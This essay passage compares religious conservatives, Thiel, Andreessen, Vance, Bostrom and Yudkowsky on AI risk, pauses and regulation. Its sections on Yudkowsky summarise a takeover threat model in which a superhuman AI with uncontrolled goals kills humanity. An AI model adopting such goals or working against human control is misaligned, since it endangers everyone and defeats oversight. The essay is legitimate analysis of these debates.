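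Douthat also asked whether Thiel wanted the human race to endure. Thiel hesitated for so long that clips went viral. Know Your Meme, a site that documents internet jokes, reports that he said he wasn't "opposed to that." That account makes him sound colder than he was, because he said yes when Douthat asked again whether humanity should survive.

The evangelical magazine WORLD defended Thiel's pause. Its article *Peter Thiel talks about the Antichrist* argues that people fear Armageddon too much and the Antichrist too little, and will give up their freedom to anyone who promises safety. On this reading, Thiel paused because wanting to survive at any price is the weakness a tyrant would exploit.

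Thiel's next remarks suggest a different reason. He complained that transhumanism aims too low because it would change only the body, while Christianity promises to transform the soul as well. Douthat replied that Christians expect this transformation to come from God's grace, and that a person who attempts it alone with machines will probably end up as a character in a dystopia. Thiel had agreed that humanity should survive, but he hadn't said how much of present human nature he wanted to keep.

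### Thiel's position since the interview

Thiel's views have hardened. In September 2025 he gave four private lectures on the Antichrist in San Francisco. The Week's *Religion* quotes him describing the modern Antichrist as "a Luddite who wants to stop all science" and naming Thunberg and Yudkowsky. He repeated the series near the Vatican in March 2026. According to the National Catholic Reporter, the Catholic universities first associated with those lectures later denied any official part in them.

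On June 30, Thiel told an audience at the Aspen Ideas Festival that Leo XIV's encyclical might influence American policymakers but would hardly influence Chinese ones. Because it would slow only the United States, he said, the pope was in effect "working for the Chinese Communists." The audience laughed. Massimo Faggioli, a church historian, told the National Catholic Reporter that this was the mentality of people at war, who think anyone not working with them is working for the enemy.

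In July, Thiel and Wolfe published a second essay in First Things, "The Pope and the Antichrist." Lichtenberg describes their Antichrist as a kindly administrator who speaks of safety, ethics and global coordination. He notes how closely this figure resembles the people who want to regulate Thiel's investments, and objects that calling regulators the Antichrist's helpers ends any honest discussion of regulation. The resemblance proves little by itself, since a belief can be true even if it profits the person who holds it. But Lichtenberg is right about the effect on debate. It is much harder for officials to compromise with someone who thinks laboratory inspections prepare the way for the Antichrist than with a company that only wants fewer of them.

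Thiel and Wolfe rely on a story that the Russian philosopher Vladimir Solovyov published in 1900. Solovyov's Antichrist does bring peace, and he wins over most Christians by giving each church what it has always wanted. But Elder John, the leader of the Orthodox Christians who refuse his offer, exposes him by asking what he believes about Christ, a question he can't answer. Because this test is about faith, a Christian who inspected AI laboratories could pass it.

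People have also misidentified the Antichrist many times. Word on Fire's *Slouching Toward Silicon Valley?* (2026) recalls internet theories that gave the role to Barack Obama and Donald Trump. Thiel and Wolfe's first essay lists more candidates, including several popes, Peter the Great and Franklin Roosevelt, and notes that polemicists used the name to attack their enemies. Thiel has not taken this history as a warning, and by October 2026 he was accusing Obama and Pope Leo of exploiting fears about AI, according to a headline on Fortune's *Peter Thiel* page.

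### Andreessen and the deaths from delay

Thiel's case persuades few people who don't share his religion. Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist who co-founded Netscape, made a secular case in "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto" in October 2023. In its central passage, reproduced by TechRadar, he writes that AI could prevent deaths from car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire in war. He argues that any slowing of AI will therefore cause deaths, and that letting people die by preventing the AI that would have saved them is "a form of murder."

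The manifesto had influential readers. Axios' *Civilization depends on more AI, Marc Andreessen says* (2023) reported that Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, listened to Andreessen. James Pethokoukis, whose book *The Conservative Futurist* had just come out, wrote in *My long read Q&A with Marc Andreessen on the importance of techno-optimism* that he had not yet found a word in the manifesto he disagreed with.

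Fortune (2023) asked whether anybody was seriously trying to slow AI in medicine, and 404 Media accused Andreessen of attacking a straw man. Their objection is a fair defense of the open letter, but not of the broader pause Noonan called for, which made no exception for medicine.

Fortune's other question was about the lives that AI might end. Suppose AI would save a million lives a year, so that delaying it by a year would cause a million deaths. The world has about eight billion people, so the delay would still save more lives than it took, on average, if it lowered the chance of human extinction by more than one in 8,000. Even if AI could prevent every death, about 60 million a year, the delay would only need to lower the chance by about one in 130. Andreessen counts only the deaths that delay would cause. His conclusion depends on delay doing almost nothing to make AI safer. That might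 be true, but he would have to argue for it, as Amodei did about a pause in 2023.

The word "murder" is also hard to defend. Most people distinguish between killing someone and failing to bring about an invention that would have saved him. Otherwise, a venture capitalist who funded video games or cryptocurrency instead of medical research would be guilty too, and Andreessen's firm has invested heavily in both games and cryptocurrency. A government that blocks a lifesaving drug for no good reason does bear some responsibility for the resulting deaths. But a regulator who delays a drug to test it isn't a murderer, even if the drug turns out to be safe.

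Andreessen doesn't seem to have softened his position. In 2025 his firm helped fund Leading the Future, a political committee that spends against candidates who favor stricter AI rules.

### Vance and a pause that China might ignore

Vice President J.D. Vance is close to Thiel. He once worked for an investment firm that Thiel co-founded, and Thiel gave $15 million to a group supporting Vance's 2022 Senate campaign. In his memoir *Communion*, Vance credits Thiel with an important part in his path to the Catholic Church. But Vance has sounded less certain than Thiel about AI.

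In February 2025, at a summit in Paris, Vance said that the AI future would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety." Fortune (2025) described him at the time as a vocal critic of European technology rules. Douthat interviewed him three months later, and RealClearReligion (2025) listed the interview on May 21. Douthat asked whether the American government could pause AI if it seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know. He feared that if America paused and China didn't, Americans might end up enslaved to AI that Beijing controlled.

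Noonan had answered this objection in 2023 with her comparison to organ harvesting. It concerns a pause by America alone, so Vance would be satisfied if China joined the pause and inspectors confirmed it. Thiel would object to such a pause even more strongly, because he most fears an international body with the power to stop research. Someone who accepted both men's arguments could never support a pause, whether by America alone or jointly with other countries, however dangerous AI became. Thiel came close to this position at Aspen, where he attacked the pope for restraining only one side.

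The evidence on how China would behave is mixed. At the Paris summit, the Chinese vice premier, Zhang Guoqing, said that Beijing wanted to help set global rules for AI. Fortune noted that China also promotes open-source AI abroad, which critics see as a way to spread its influence. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, the guest on *China's Not the Problem. We Are* (2026), an episode of Interesting Times with Ross Douthat, doubted that the two countries were even in a race, because they want very different things from AI. If Chan is right, an American pause would do the United States less harm than Vance supposed. But countries with different aims can still threaten each other, and China could change its aims quickly if America stopped.

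The administration has since weakened Vance's argument. In 2026 it imposed export controls on Anthropic's models and moved toward limiting the release of new models, without waiting for China to do the same. Those measures limited who could use finished models, which is much less than pausing development, but they show that the government will hold back American companies when it is alarmed enough.

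Vance also told Douthat that the Church, unlike the American government, was equipped to give moral leadership on AI. Pope Leo wrote his encyclical a year later, and Thiel accused him of helping the Communists.

### Two conservative alternatives

Some religious writers welcome AI for reasons that have little to do with China or the Antichrist. First Things' *AI as Liberation* responds to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book about superintelligence. The essay predicts that AI will free people from meritocracy. The British sociologist Michael Young coined that word in 1958 for a society that rewards the clever and skillful, which he thought would produce anxious, conformist elites who measured themselves by success. The essay imagines a young doctor who watches software read a scan before she has put on her coat. Once she can no longer base her worth on her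 career, she may remember that she matters because God made her in his image. The essay draws on the Israeli computer scientist Moshe Koppel, who thinks prayer, Scripture and the Sabbath will keep their value because they lie outside the market and nobody can do them for you.

Leo uses this doctrine to defend people against machines, but in the essay it makes losing work to machines seem like good news. People who lose their work don't reliably turn to religion. Since the 1970s, churchgoing has fallen more among white Americans without college degrees, whose jobs became less secure, than among white graduates. Someone who loses a job can also lose the routine, marriage and friends that brought him to church. The essay also contains little about extinction beyond the observation that everyone is not dying yet. Yudkowsky and Soares would agree with that observation, because their warning is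 about a machine that nobody has built yet.

*A Conservative Approach to AGI*, an essay in The American Mind, is closer to the columnists' view. The Claremont Institute, a conservative think tank, publishes the magazine. The essay calls the alignment problem "original sin in silicon" and argues that machines will inherit our flaws, so we must restrain them for the same reason that the American founders divided power among fallible men. It recommends "stewardship," by which it means using technology to strengthen human judgment and relationships instead of replacing them. It also mocks the boast in Andreessen's manifesto about "making sand think."

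Original sin is a good argument for caution but a poor description of the technical problem, because a system can be dangerous without resembling the people who made it. The same objection applies to Noonan's claim about the builders' character. The essay's practical advice is better. It would leave most decisions to the states, following the Catholic principle of subsidiarity, under which a larger body shouldn't do what a smaller one can. But it says that existential risks require federal and international coordination, and that Americans might choose not to build capabilities that could escape their control. It also argues that America should lead in a race with China, but doesn't say what should happen if winning depended on a capability too dangerous to build.

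### Where the tech right and the columnists disagree

Each side accuses the other of hubris. Noonan finds it in people who build machines in the hope of becoming like God. Hagy (2023), in *Marc Andreessen's 'Techno-Optimist Manifesto' says the myth of Frankenstein*, quotes Andreessen's complaint that stories of inventors whose creations turn on them haunt "our nightmares," so Andreessen regards the fear of hubris as a superstition. Thiel takes that fear more seriously. He and Wolfe point out that Francis Bacon's imaginary scientists aim at "the effecting of all things possible," a power the Bible reserves for God. But Thiel sees the worst pride in a ruler who promises to make the world safe. The Catholic Church's catechism is closer to Noonan's view. It describes the Antichrist's deception as man glorifying himself in place of God, which people can do in a laboratory as easily as in a government.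 Seen & Unseen, a Christian magazine, adds that nobody should assume people alone can save the world, and says Thiel sounds as though he assumes this.

The columnists and the tech right also disagree about whether to fear companies or governments more. French objects to unelected executives, while Thiel objects to a government with no rivals. DiResta, Hale and Patja (2026), in *Pope Leo XIV Takes on Silicon Valley*, suggest reading the encyclical as an attack on centralized power, which would cover both companies and governments. That position is more sensible because the two often work together, as when Palantir sells its software to a government. Thiel's warning applies to the world congress Noonan proposed in 2023, since she never said who would restrain it, but it hardly applies to a national licensing agency whose decisions courts can overturn.

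Their views of progress also differ, though less obviously. Mulgrave (2026), in *Peter Thiel's katechon theology*, attributes to Thiel the belief that technological advance is the enemy of tyranny. Printing presses and smuggled radios support that belief, but facial recognition cameras do not. Thiel also gives progress a religious meaning, and sees mastering nature as part of the story that begins in Genesis. In a 2015 essay quoted in the Public Intellectuals Project's *Godly Capitalism and The Movement to Order*, he wrote, "The tyranny of Chance will give way to the providence of God." Carney and Berry believe a good life depends on limits that technology can't remove without spoiling it. Noonan asked what AI was for, and neither Thiel's nor Andreessen's belief in progress explains what any particular system is for.

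On tradition, Thiel appeals to the katechon, the mysterious force in Paul's second letter to the Thessalonians that holds back the Antichrist. Farrow, in *Corrupting the Katechon*, traces Thiel's interest to the theologian Wolfgang Palaver, who introduced him decades ago to the German jurist Carl Schmitt's work. Thiel's use of the letter is awkward because Paul's villain is a man of lawlessness, while Thiel's, as Genealogies of Modernity points out, is guilty of too much law. The katechon is also a restrainer, so a Christian could just as well cast an AI regulator in that role. The American Mind looks to Edmund Burke, who saw society as a partnership among the dead, the living and the unborn, and a reader of Burke has good reason to avoid taking risks with the unborn. Douthat believes in the same scriptures as Thiel but is less apocalyptic about them, as he said on Conversations with Tyler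 in *Ross Douthat on Why Religion Makes More Sense Than You Think*.

Some of these disputes are about facts. Researchers can study why technology slowed down, whether arms treaties have ever grown into governments, and what China does when another country holds back. They can also try to estimate how much a year's delay would reduce the risk from AI, though only roughly. New evidence could change the mind of someone who shares Vance's worry, and it ought to matter to Andreessen, whose argument depends on a count of lives.

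Better evidence would not settle the moral disagreements. Even if everyone agreed on the chance of a disaster, Thiel would accept more danger than Noonan to keep a world government from forming. He and Carney would still disagree about whether people should try to escape human limits. Andreessen treats delay as a wrong to the people AI could have saved, while French thinks it wrong for executives to expose everyone to a danger nobody elected them to impose. A person can believe both, which raises the question of who gets to decide between them. Andreessen's manifesto leaves that decision largely to the market, where people who never buy the product have no say in the risk.

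## How the columnists' reasoning differs from effective altruism's

Marc Andreessen counted the lives AI might save and concluded that nobody should slow it down. Effective altruists who prioritize existential risk also count lives, but they include people who might be born over the next billion years, and they usually conclude that caution is better. The columnists rarely count lives. They sometimes want the same measures as effective altruists, such as audits or slower development, but they argue from beliefs about pride, accountability and human dignity. A fact that would refute one side's argument may therefore hardly affect the other's.

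### A hundred million lives from a tiny reduction in risk

The best-known version of the calculation comes from Nick Bostrom, the philosopher whose fable of the sparrows Douthat borrowed. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), he argued that on many theories of value, even a fairly small reduction in existential risk has enormous value. To keep his figures conservative, he left out space colonies and minds that run as software, and assumed only that humanity lasts another billion years on Earth, with a billion people alive at any time.

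A billion people multiplied by a billion years gives 10¹⁸ years of human life. If each person lives for up to a hundred years, that makes at least 10¹⁶ lives. Bostrom then imagined lowering existential risk by one millionth (10⁻⁶) of one percentage point (10⁻²), which is 10⁻⁸, or one chance in 100 million. Multiplying this by 10¹⁶ lives makes the reduction worth 100 million lives on average.

The calculation counts a life that never begins as a loss comparable to a death, which many people reject. If only the eight billion people now alive count, the same reduction in risk is worth 80 lives instead of 100 million.

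David Thorstad, in *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, accepts for the sake of argument that future lives count but thinks such estimates are far too high. He also mentions one by the philosophers Hilary Greaves and Will MacAskill, in which early efforts to detect asteroids saved lives at an expected cost of 14 cents each. Thorstad objects that Bostrom's reduction in risk sounds tiny only because Bostrom measures risk over the whole billion years. If the risk in each century is r and there are N centuries, the chance of a catastrophe at some point is 1 − (1 − r)ᴺ. A billion years contains ten million centuries, so a catastrophe is almost certain unless r is tiny. For humanity to have even one chance in 100 million of lasting that long, the risk in each century would have to be between one and two in a million. Many effective altruists think it is now above 10%, so they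 would have to make it tens of thousands of times smaller and keep it there.

A constant risk of 10% per century would leave humanity about ten more centuries on average, or roughly ten billion lives at the population Bostrom assumes. Lowering this century's risk by 10⁻⁸ would then be worth about a hundred lives.

A reader replied to Thorstad that the risk might not stay constant. Suppose it is 10% in each of the next ten centuries and then falls to one in a million, perhaps because people have settled other planets. Someone who thinks this has only a 5% chance of happening should still value even a minute reduction in this century's risk at tens of thousands of lives. That is a fair reply, but it makes the calculation depend on optimism as well as fear, because the future is worth so much only if people who survive the dangerous period will then be extraordinarily safe for a very long time.

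### Pascal's mugging

The standard objection to the calculation is that it lets tiny probabilities outweigh certain benefits. Suppose a government can either save a million people from malaria for certain or spend the same money on a project that lowers existential risk by one in 100 million. The project is a hundred times better by Bostrom's arithmetic. But in 99,999,999 cases out of 100 million it would make no difference and the million people would die, so most people would tell the government to save them.

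Multiplying in this way can also justify almost anything. Eliezer Yudkowsky named the problem "Pascal's mugging" in 2007, and Bostrom later turned it into a dialogue. A mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to bring him a magical reward the next day. However unlikely Pascal thinks this is, the mugger can promise a reward big enough to make up for it. If Pascal always follows the expected value, he has to hand over the wallet.

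In practice, nobody can tell a project that lowers existential risk by 10⁻⁸ from one that does nothing or raises it by the same amount. A grant for AI safety research, for example, might also help a company build a more powerful model.

Ignoring all small probabilities would be a mistake, though. The chance of dying on any one car trip is well below one in a million, but wearing a seat belt is sensible because people take thousands of trips.

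The objection matters less for AI than one might expect, because the people most worried about AI, such as Hinton, think the risk is large. Even a 1% chance that AI kills everyone means 80 million deaths on average, not counting future generations. But one person can usually do little about even a large risk. A treaty between governments might lower the risk by several percentage points, while a donation or a newspaper column might lower it by 10⁻⁸ or less. The objection is therefore more serious for a donor choosing between charities than for a legislature considering a law.

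### Yudkowsky's argument from control

Yudkowsky's 2023 essay in TIME, which Noonan quoted, contains no calculation like Bostrom's. He argued that if anyone built a superhuman AI under anything like current conditions, everyone on Earth would most likely die, and he specified that he didn't mean a remote chance. In his view, developers didn't know how to make an AI care about people, and an AI that didn't care could find other uses for the atoms people are made of. Developers also couldn't learn by trial and error, because a failure with the first such system would leave nobody to try again. AI had taken more than 60 years to reach its 2023 abilities, and he thought that making a superhuman system safe could take at least half as long. He wrote that hearing OpenAI's plan to have a future AI do this work should be enough to make a sensible person panic.

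Yudkowsky compared humanity's position to that of a ten-year-old playing chess against a top program, or the 11th century fighting the 21st. These comparisons show who would win a conflict but don't show that one would happen. He expects a conflict because developers can't choose their systems' goals. But if nobody knows what goals a system will have, it is hard to be so confident that they will be fatal to people. He could answer that few of the goals an AI might have would leave room for people. Whether he is right then depends on how much training on human writing and human approval narrows the range of goals. He thinks it hardly does, while his critics think the effect is large.

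He proposed an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. Governments would limit the computing power anyone could use to train a model, lower the limit as algorithms improved, and track every advanced chip sold. If a country outside the agreement built a large computing cluster, he wanted governments to be willing to destroy it with an airstrike. Since the strike might start a war, it would be absurd as a response to a risk of one in 100 million, and makes sense only if death is the likely result of letting the work continue.

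Yudkowsky is not simply an effective altruist either. He wrote in TIME that he had spent 20 years trying to get the industry to take the danger seriously, so he started well before the movement existed. Effective altruists have since read him widely and helped fund his research institute. But in the essay he writes about his partner's grief at the thought that Nina, a child who had just lost a tooth, might not grow up. He doesn't mention the movement or the trillions of people who might live in the future.

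### If disaster were very unlikely

If the chance of an AI catastrophe turned out to be only one in a million, Yudkowsky's case for a halt would fail, but Bostrom's argument would still hold, because by his arithmetic removing even that risk would be worth ten billion lives. His followers might still choose to work on a bigger danger instead of AI, such as engineered pandemics.

Without the risk of catastrophe, Noonan would have no urgent reason to want a several-year halt to AI. Her argument from Eden would still hold, because pride is a sin even when nobody gets hurt, and so would her complaint that companies with a record like Meta's shouldn't set everyone's moral rules. But those arguments support taking some decisions away from the companies, which doesn't require a halt.

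If AI posed no catastrophic risk, French's comparison with a private nuclear arsenal would be much weaker, since few people object to Boeing's chief executive controlling products that can't destroy a city. His example of Musk and Starlink would still hold, because one man can influence a war without putting humanity at risk.

Douthat would have the least to change. Only one of the three possibilities in his New World column ends ordinary human history, and in his column on the extinction of customs and faiths he expressly set the doomsayers' fears aside. He could go on telling readers to pay attention, raise children and treat certain uses of AI as sins, partly because he asks for so little. His advice makes sense whatever the risk, so a government can't use it to decide how much to give up to reduce that risk.

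### If the builders were wise and accountable

If AI were just as dangerous but the people building it were wise and answered to the public, almost none of Noonan's 2023 argument would still apply, since she thought AI would be as good or bad as its creators. More of the argument in her 2026 columns would apply, because AI agents can break into a power company's network even if the person who built them is humble. French would get most of what he wants, though he would still object to wise executives whom nobody had elected.

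If a wise chief executive were in charge, Douthat would have a reassuring answer to the question he put to Amodei, but he would know no more about what AI will turn into. The cultural losses he fears would also continue, because they come largely from users' choices, such as a student's decision not to read a book, which a chief executive can't control.

Better character would not solve the technical problem Yudkowsky described. He thought many researchers already expected a catastrophe but kept working because others would continue if they quit. A wise executive would face the same difficulty, so Yudkowsky wanted governments to step in.

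Bostrom's calculation gives a reason to lower the risk, but no reason to care who builds AI or makes the decisions about it, except where that changes the odds. By this reasoning, a dictator would be preferable to an elected government if he made extinction slightly less likely and his rule did not otherwise threaten the long-term future. French could not accept that, because he thinks it is wrong to impose even a small danger on people who have no say in it.

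| | Bostrom | Yudkowsky | Noonan | Douthat | French |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **What is feared** | Loss of humanity's whole future | Death of everyone now alive | A great disaster caused by arrogant people | Cultural loss, and possibly extinction | Destructive power in private hands |
| **Who is at fault** | Nobody in particular | An industry racing ahead of its knowledge | The builders, and later Trump | No single group | Unelected executives, and officials who don't restrain them |
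| **How uncertainty is handled** | Multiplies probability by lives | Treats death as the likely result | Warns without giving odds | Keeps several possibilities open | Asks who decides, not how likely disaster is |
| **What is valued** | Every future life | Survival | Humility and conscience | People and what they pass on | Democratic control |
| **What remedy is proposed** | Give priority to reducing existential risk | An indefinite worldwide halt | A pause of years, later narrower limits and audits | Attention, moral rules and gradual regulation | New laws and a change in culture |

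Douthat and effective altruists differ most sharply in how they handle conflicting testimony. Douthat wrote that everyone he talked to about AI told him something different, and he reported three accounts without ranking them. An effective altruist would assign each a probability, perhaps 60% that AI will resemble the internet, 35% that it will bring a new Industrial Revolution, and 5% that it will end ordinary human history. If that last outcome meant everyone's death, it would dominate the calculation, because a 5% chance of eight billion deaths equals 400 million expected deaths.

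Douthat could rightly say that any weights he gave would be invented. But a government that does nothing about a possible catastrophe is acting as though the catastrophe were unlikely or not worth the effort of preventing, even if it never states any weights. Stating rough odds at least lets other people see that assumption and argue with it.

### Borrowed warnings

The columnists get much of their evidence from people who worry about existential risk in secular terms. Noonan has cited Hinton, Amodei and Yudkowsky, and Douthat has drawn on Bostrom, Alexander and Kokotajlo. They accept the warnings without adopting the calculation behind them, and sometimes they use the evidence for a different purpose. Yudkowsky quoted Satya Nadella's boast about making Google dance to show that the industry was far from taking a technical problem seriously. Noonan used the same boast in a column about men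 who want to be God.

The borrowing doesn't make Noonan's conclusion wrong, and Yudkowsky might welcome some of it. He wrote in TIME that when people outside the industry first heard about the risk that an AI could cause human extinction, some suggested not building such an AI. He found this saner than anything he had heard from the industry in 20 years. Noonan reacted in roughly the same way, though she asked for a pause of a few years and he wanted a halt with no end date.

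The shared sources limit how much evidence the columns add. If Noonan and Douthat both become more worried after hearing Amodei, a reader learns what Amodei thinks and how two intelligent people responded to him, but doesn't get two independent confirmations of the danger. The columnists' own contribution is what they say about pride, trust and culture, which Amodei's technical knowledge doesn't settle.

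### Effective altruists who oppose a pause

Bostrom's arithmetic suggests that little is lost by waiting. Ten years is one part in 100 million of a billion years, so even if a ten-year pause wasted those years completely, it would be worthwhile if it lowered existential risk by more than one chance in 100 million. Effective altruists can accept this and still oppose a pause if they think it would raise the risk, as some of them do.

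Others want to slow AI down but don't support every way of doing it. When the six-month letter appeared, the blog Planned Obsolescence published a response that the Effective Altruism Forum later carried. Its writer wanted AI to slow down immediately and thought the most important time to stop would be just before anyone built a model that could make humans obsolete. The writer thought people would have a much better chance with twenty years than with five, partly because researchers finally had models good enough to study. But instead of a six-month pause, the writer preferred compulsory audits before companies trained dangerous models. A six-month limit at the level of GPT-4 would have bound only OpenAI, since hardly anyone else could train something bigger in that time. Rivals would have caught up, and OpenAI might have responded with an even larger training run after the six months.

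Readers discussed Matthew Barnett's objections beneath the Planned Obsolescence post. Barnett considered a close race more dangerous than a clear lead, because a company that is well ahead has room to slow down at the critical moment. He also pointed out that AI improves through better algorithms as well as bigger training runs. If governments banned only the big runs, algorithms would keep improving, and lifting the ban all at once could cause a sudden jump in AI's abilities. This might happen during a war, for example, if the United States wanted powerful AI to win it.

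Better chips could make the jump larger. From 2006 to 2021, the computing power a dollar bought doubled about every two and a half years. At that rate, the same budget would buy 16 times as much after a ten-year pause. Opponents also expect a pause to drive researchers to countries with looser rules and leave safety researchers testing their ideas on outdated models.

Their most serious objection is to enforcement. Stopping every country from cheating for as long as necessary might require an authority that nobody could escape or remove. If that authority became a permanent global tyranny, it would itself be an existential catastrophe. Thiel fears something similar, but these effective altruists treat it as one risk among others and don't appeal to prophecy.

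The objection that researchers would evade a pause by moving abroad applies to a weak pause, while the objection that a pause would create a global tyranny applies to a strict one. Opponents know this and argue that a pause is bad either way. But in a pause between these extremes, the few countries that can make advanced chips could agree to limits, let inspectors check them and keep the right to withdraw. They could also relax the limits gradually to avoid a sudden jump. Some countries might still cheat, but the agreement would not need a world government.

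Yudkowsky's plan doesn't need one either, but it relies on the threat of war. In notes added after the TIME essay, he explained that allies should be willing to bomb a forbidden data center even if its owner threatened nuclear retaliation, but he denied proposing a nuclear first strike. He wrote that all law ultimately rests on force and that people who propose laws should be honest about that. His precedent was Israel's 1981 attack on Iraq's unfinished Osirak reactor, which is a doubtful example because some historians believe the attack led Saddam Hussein to expand a secret weapons program.

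Bostrom himself may not want the strictest measures. According to the Hindustan Times' September 2026 column *Will the AI frenzy add up to anything?*, he was worried that opinion was swinging too far toward caution. That worry is consistent with his calculation, because if humanity needs advanced technology to reach its long future, excessive caution could also prevent that future.

Noonan assumed in 2023 that a longer pause would be safer. It would give researchers more time, but it would also give chips more time to improve, and she proposed no way of ending it gradually. The limits on computing power she endorsed in November 2026 are easier to adjust than a pause.

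### Poulos and the evil god

A different attack on the doomsayers came from the religious right. In May, James Poulos, editor at large of Blaze Media, called their belief "The Evil God Delusion" (Blaze Media, 2026). He began with Richard Dawkins's fondness for Claude, which he saw as the utopian version of the same mistake. In his view, Dawkins credited a machine with a mind, and the doomsayers credit one with nearly divine power and malice. Poulos argued that no Christian or other monotheist could accept this, because evil spirits may exist but an evil god can't, even if people try to build one.

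However, the doomsayers' argument doesn't require AI to be an evil god. An asteroid or a virus could kill everyone without being divine. Yudkowsky wrote that the AI would neither love people nor hate them. Poulos anticipated this point by citing the French philosopher Jean Baudrillard, who thought modern people find misfortune so unjust that they treat it as evil. That may explain why some people talk about AI as if it were a demon, but it doesn't make a catastrophe less likely.

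Poulos's deeper complaint was that the doomsayers leave God out. They believe that nobody is coming to save humanity and that people must therefore save themselves by locking AI away. He answered with a saying of the monk St. Paisios, that God will have the last word whatever happens. But Poulos also granted that free will allows people to destroy themselves. If so, a believer has the same reason as an atheist to avoid the danger.

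Noonan's imagery comes closest to what Poulos criticizes. She ended her September 2026 column in Mint with a story about President Eisenhower asking a room full of computers whether there is a God. A voice answers, "Now there is." She admitted that the tale came from a 1954 short story, but she used it to suggest what people face. In the Eden column, however, she argues that the builders want to be God and can't be, which is nearly what Poulos believes. False gods can also do real harm. The Hebrew prophets denied that idols had any power, but still condemned people who burned their children as sacrifices to them.

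Poulos's charge of leaving God out doesn't fit Douthat, who has said that Christians can trust God to give humanity time to tame AI. The two men also share a worry. Poulos thought it realistic that wicked people would convince others that an evil god had arrived, and he faulted the doomsayers for ignoring this. Douthat had warned in his column on Dawkins that people might come to treat AI as an oracle. Poulos has also written that treating AI as "the ultimate savior" would itself do damage.

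His most broadly applicable objection has little to do with theology. If people can't be trusted with powerful AI, he asked, why should anyone trust the people who restrict access to it? They could use it themselves. Like Thiel's warning, this counts against Noonan's world congress, but also against any regulator that works in secret. French raises the same problem about the executives who control AI now, and he wants voters to have the final say. Poulos complained that control tends to go to "atheist nerds" and not to "beloved saints," but it is hard to tell in advance who would deserve that trust.
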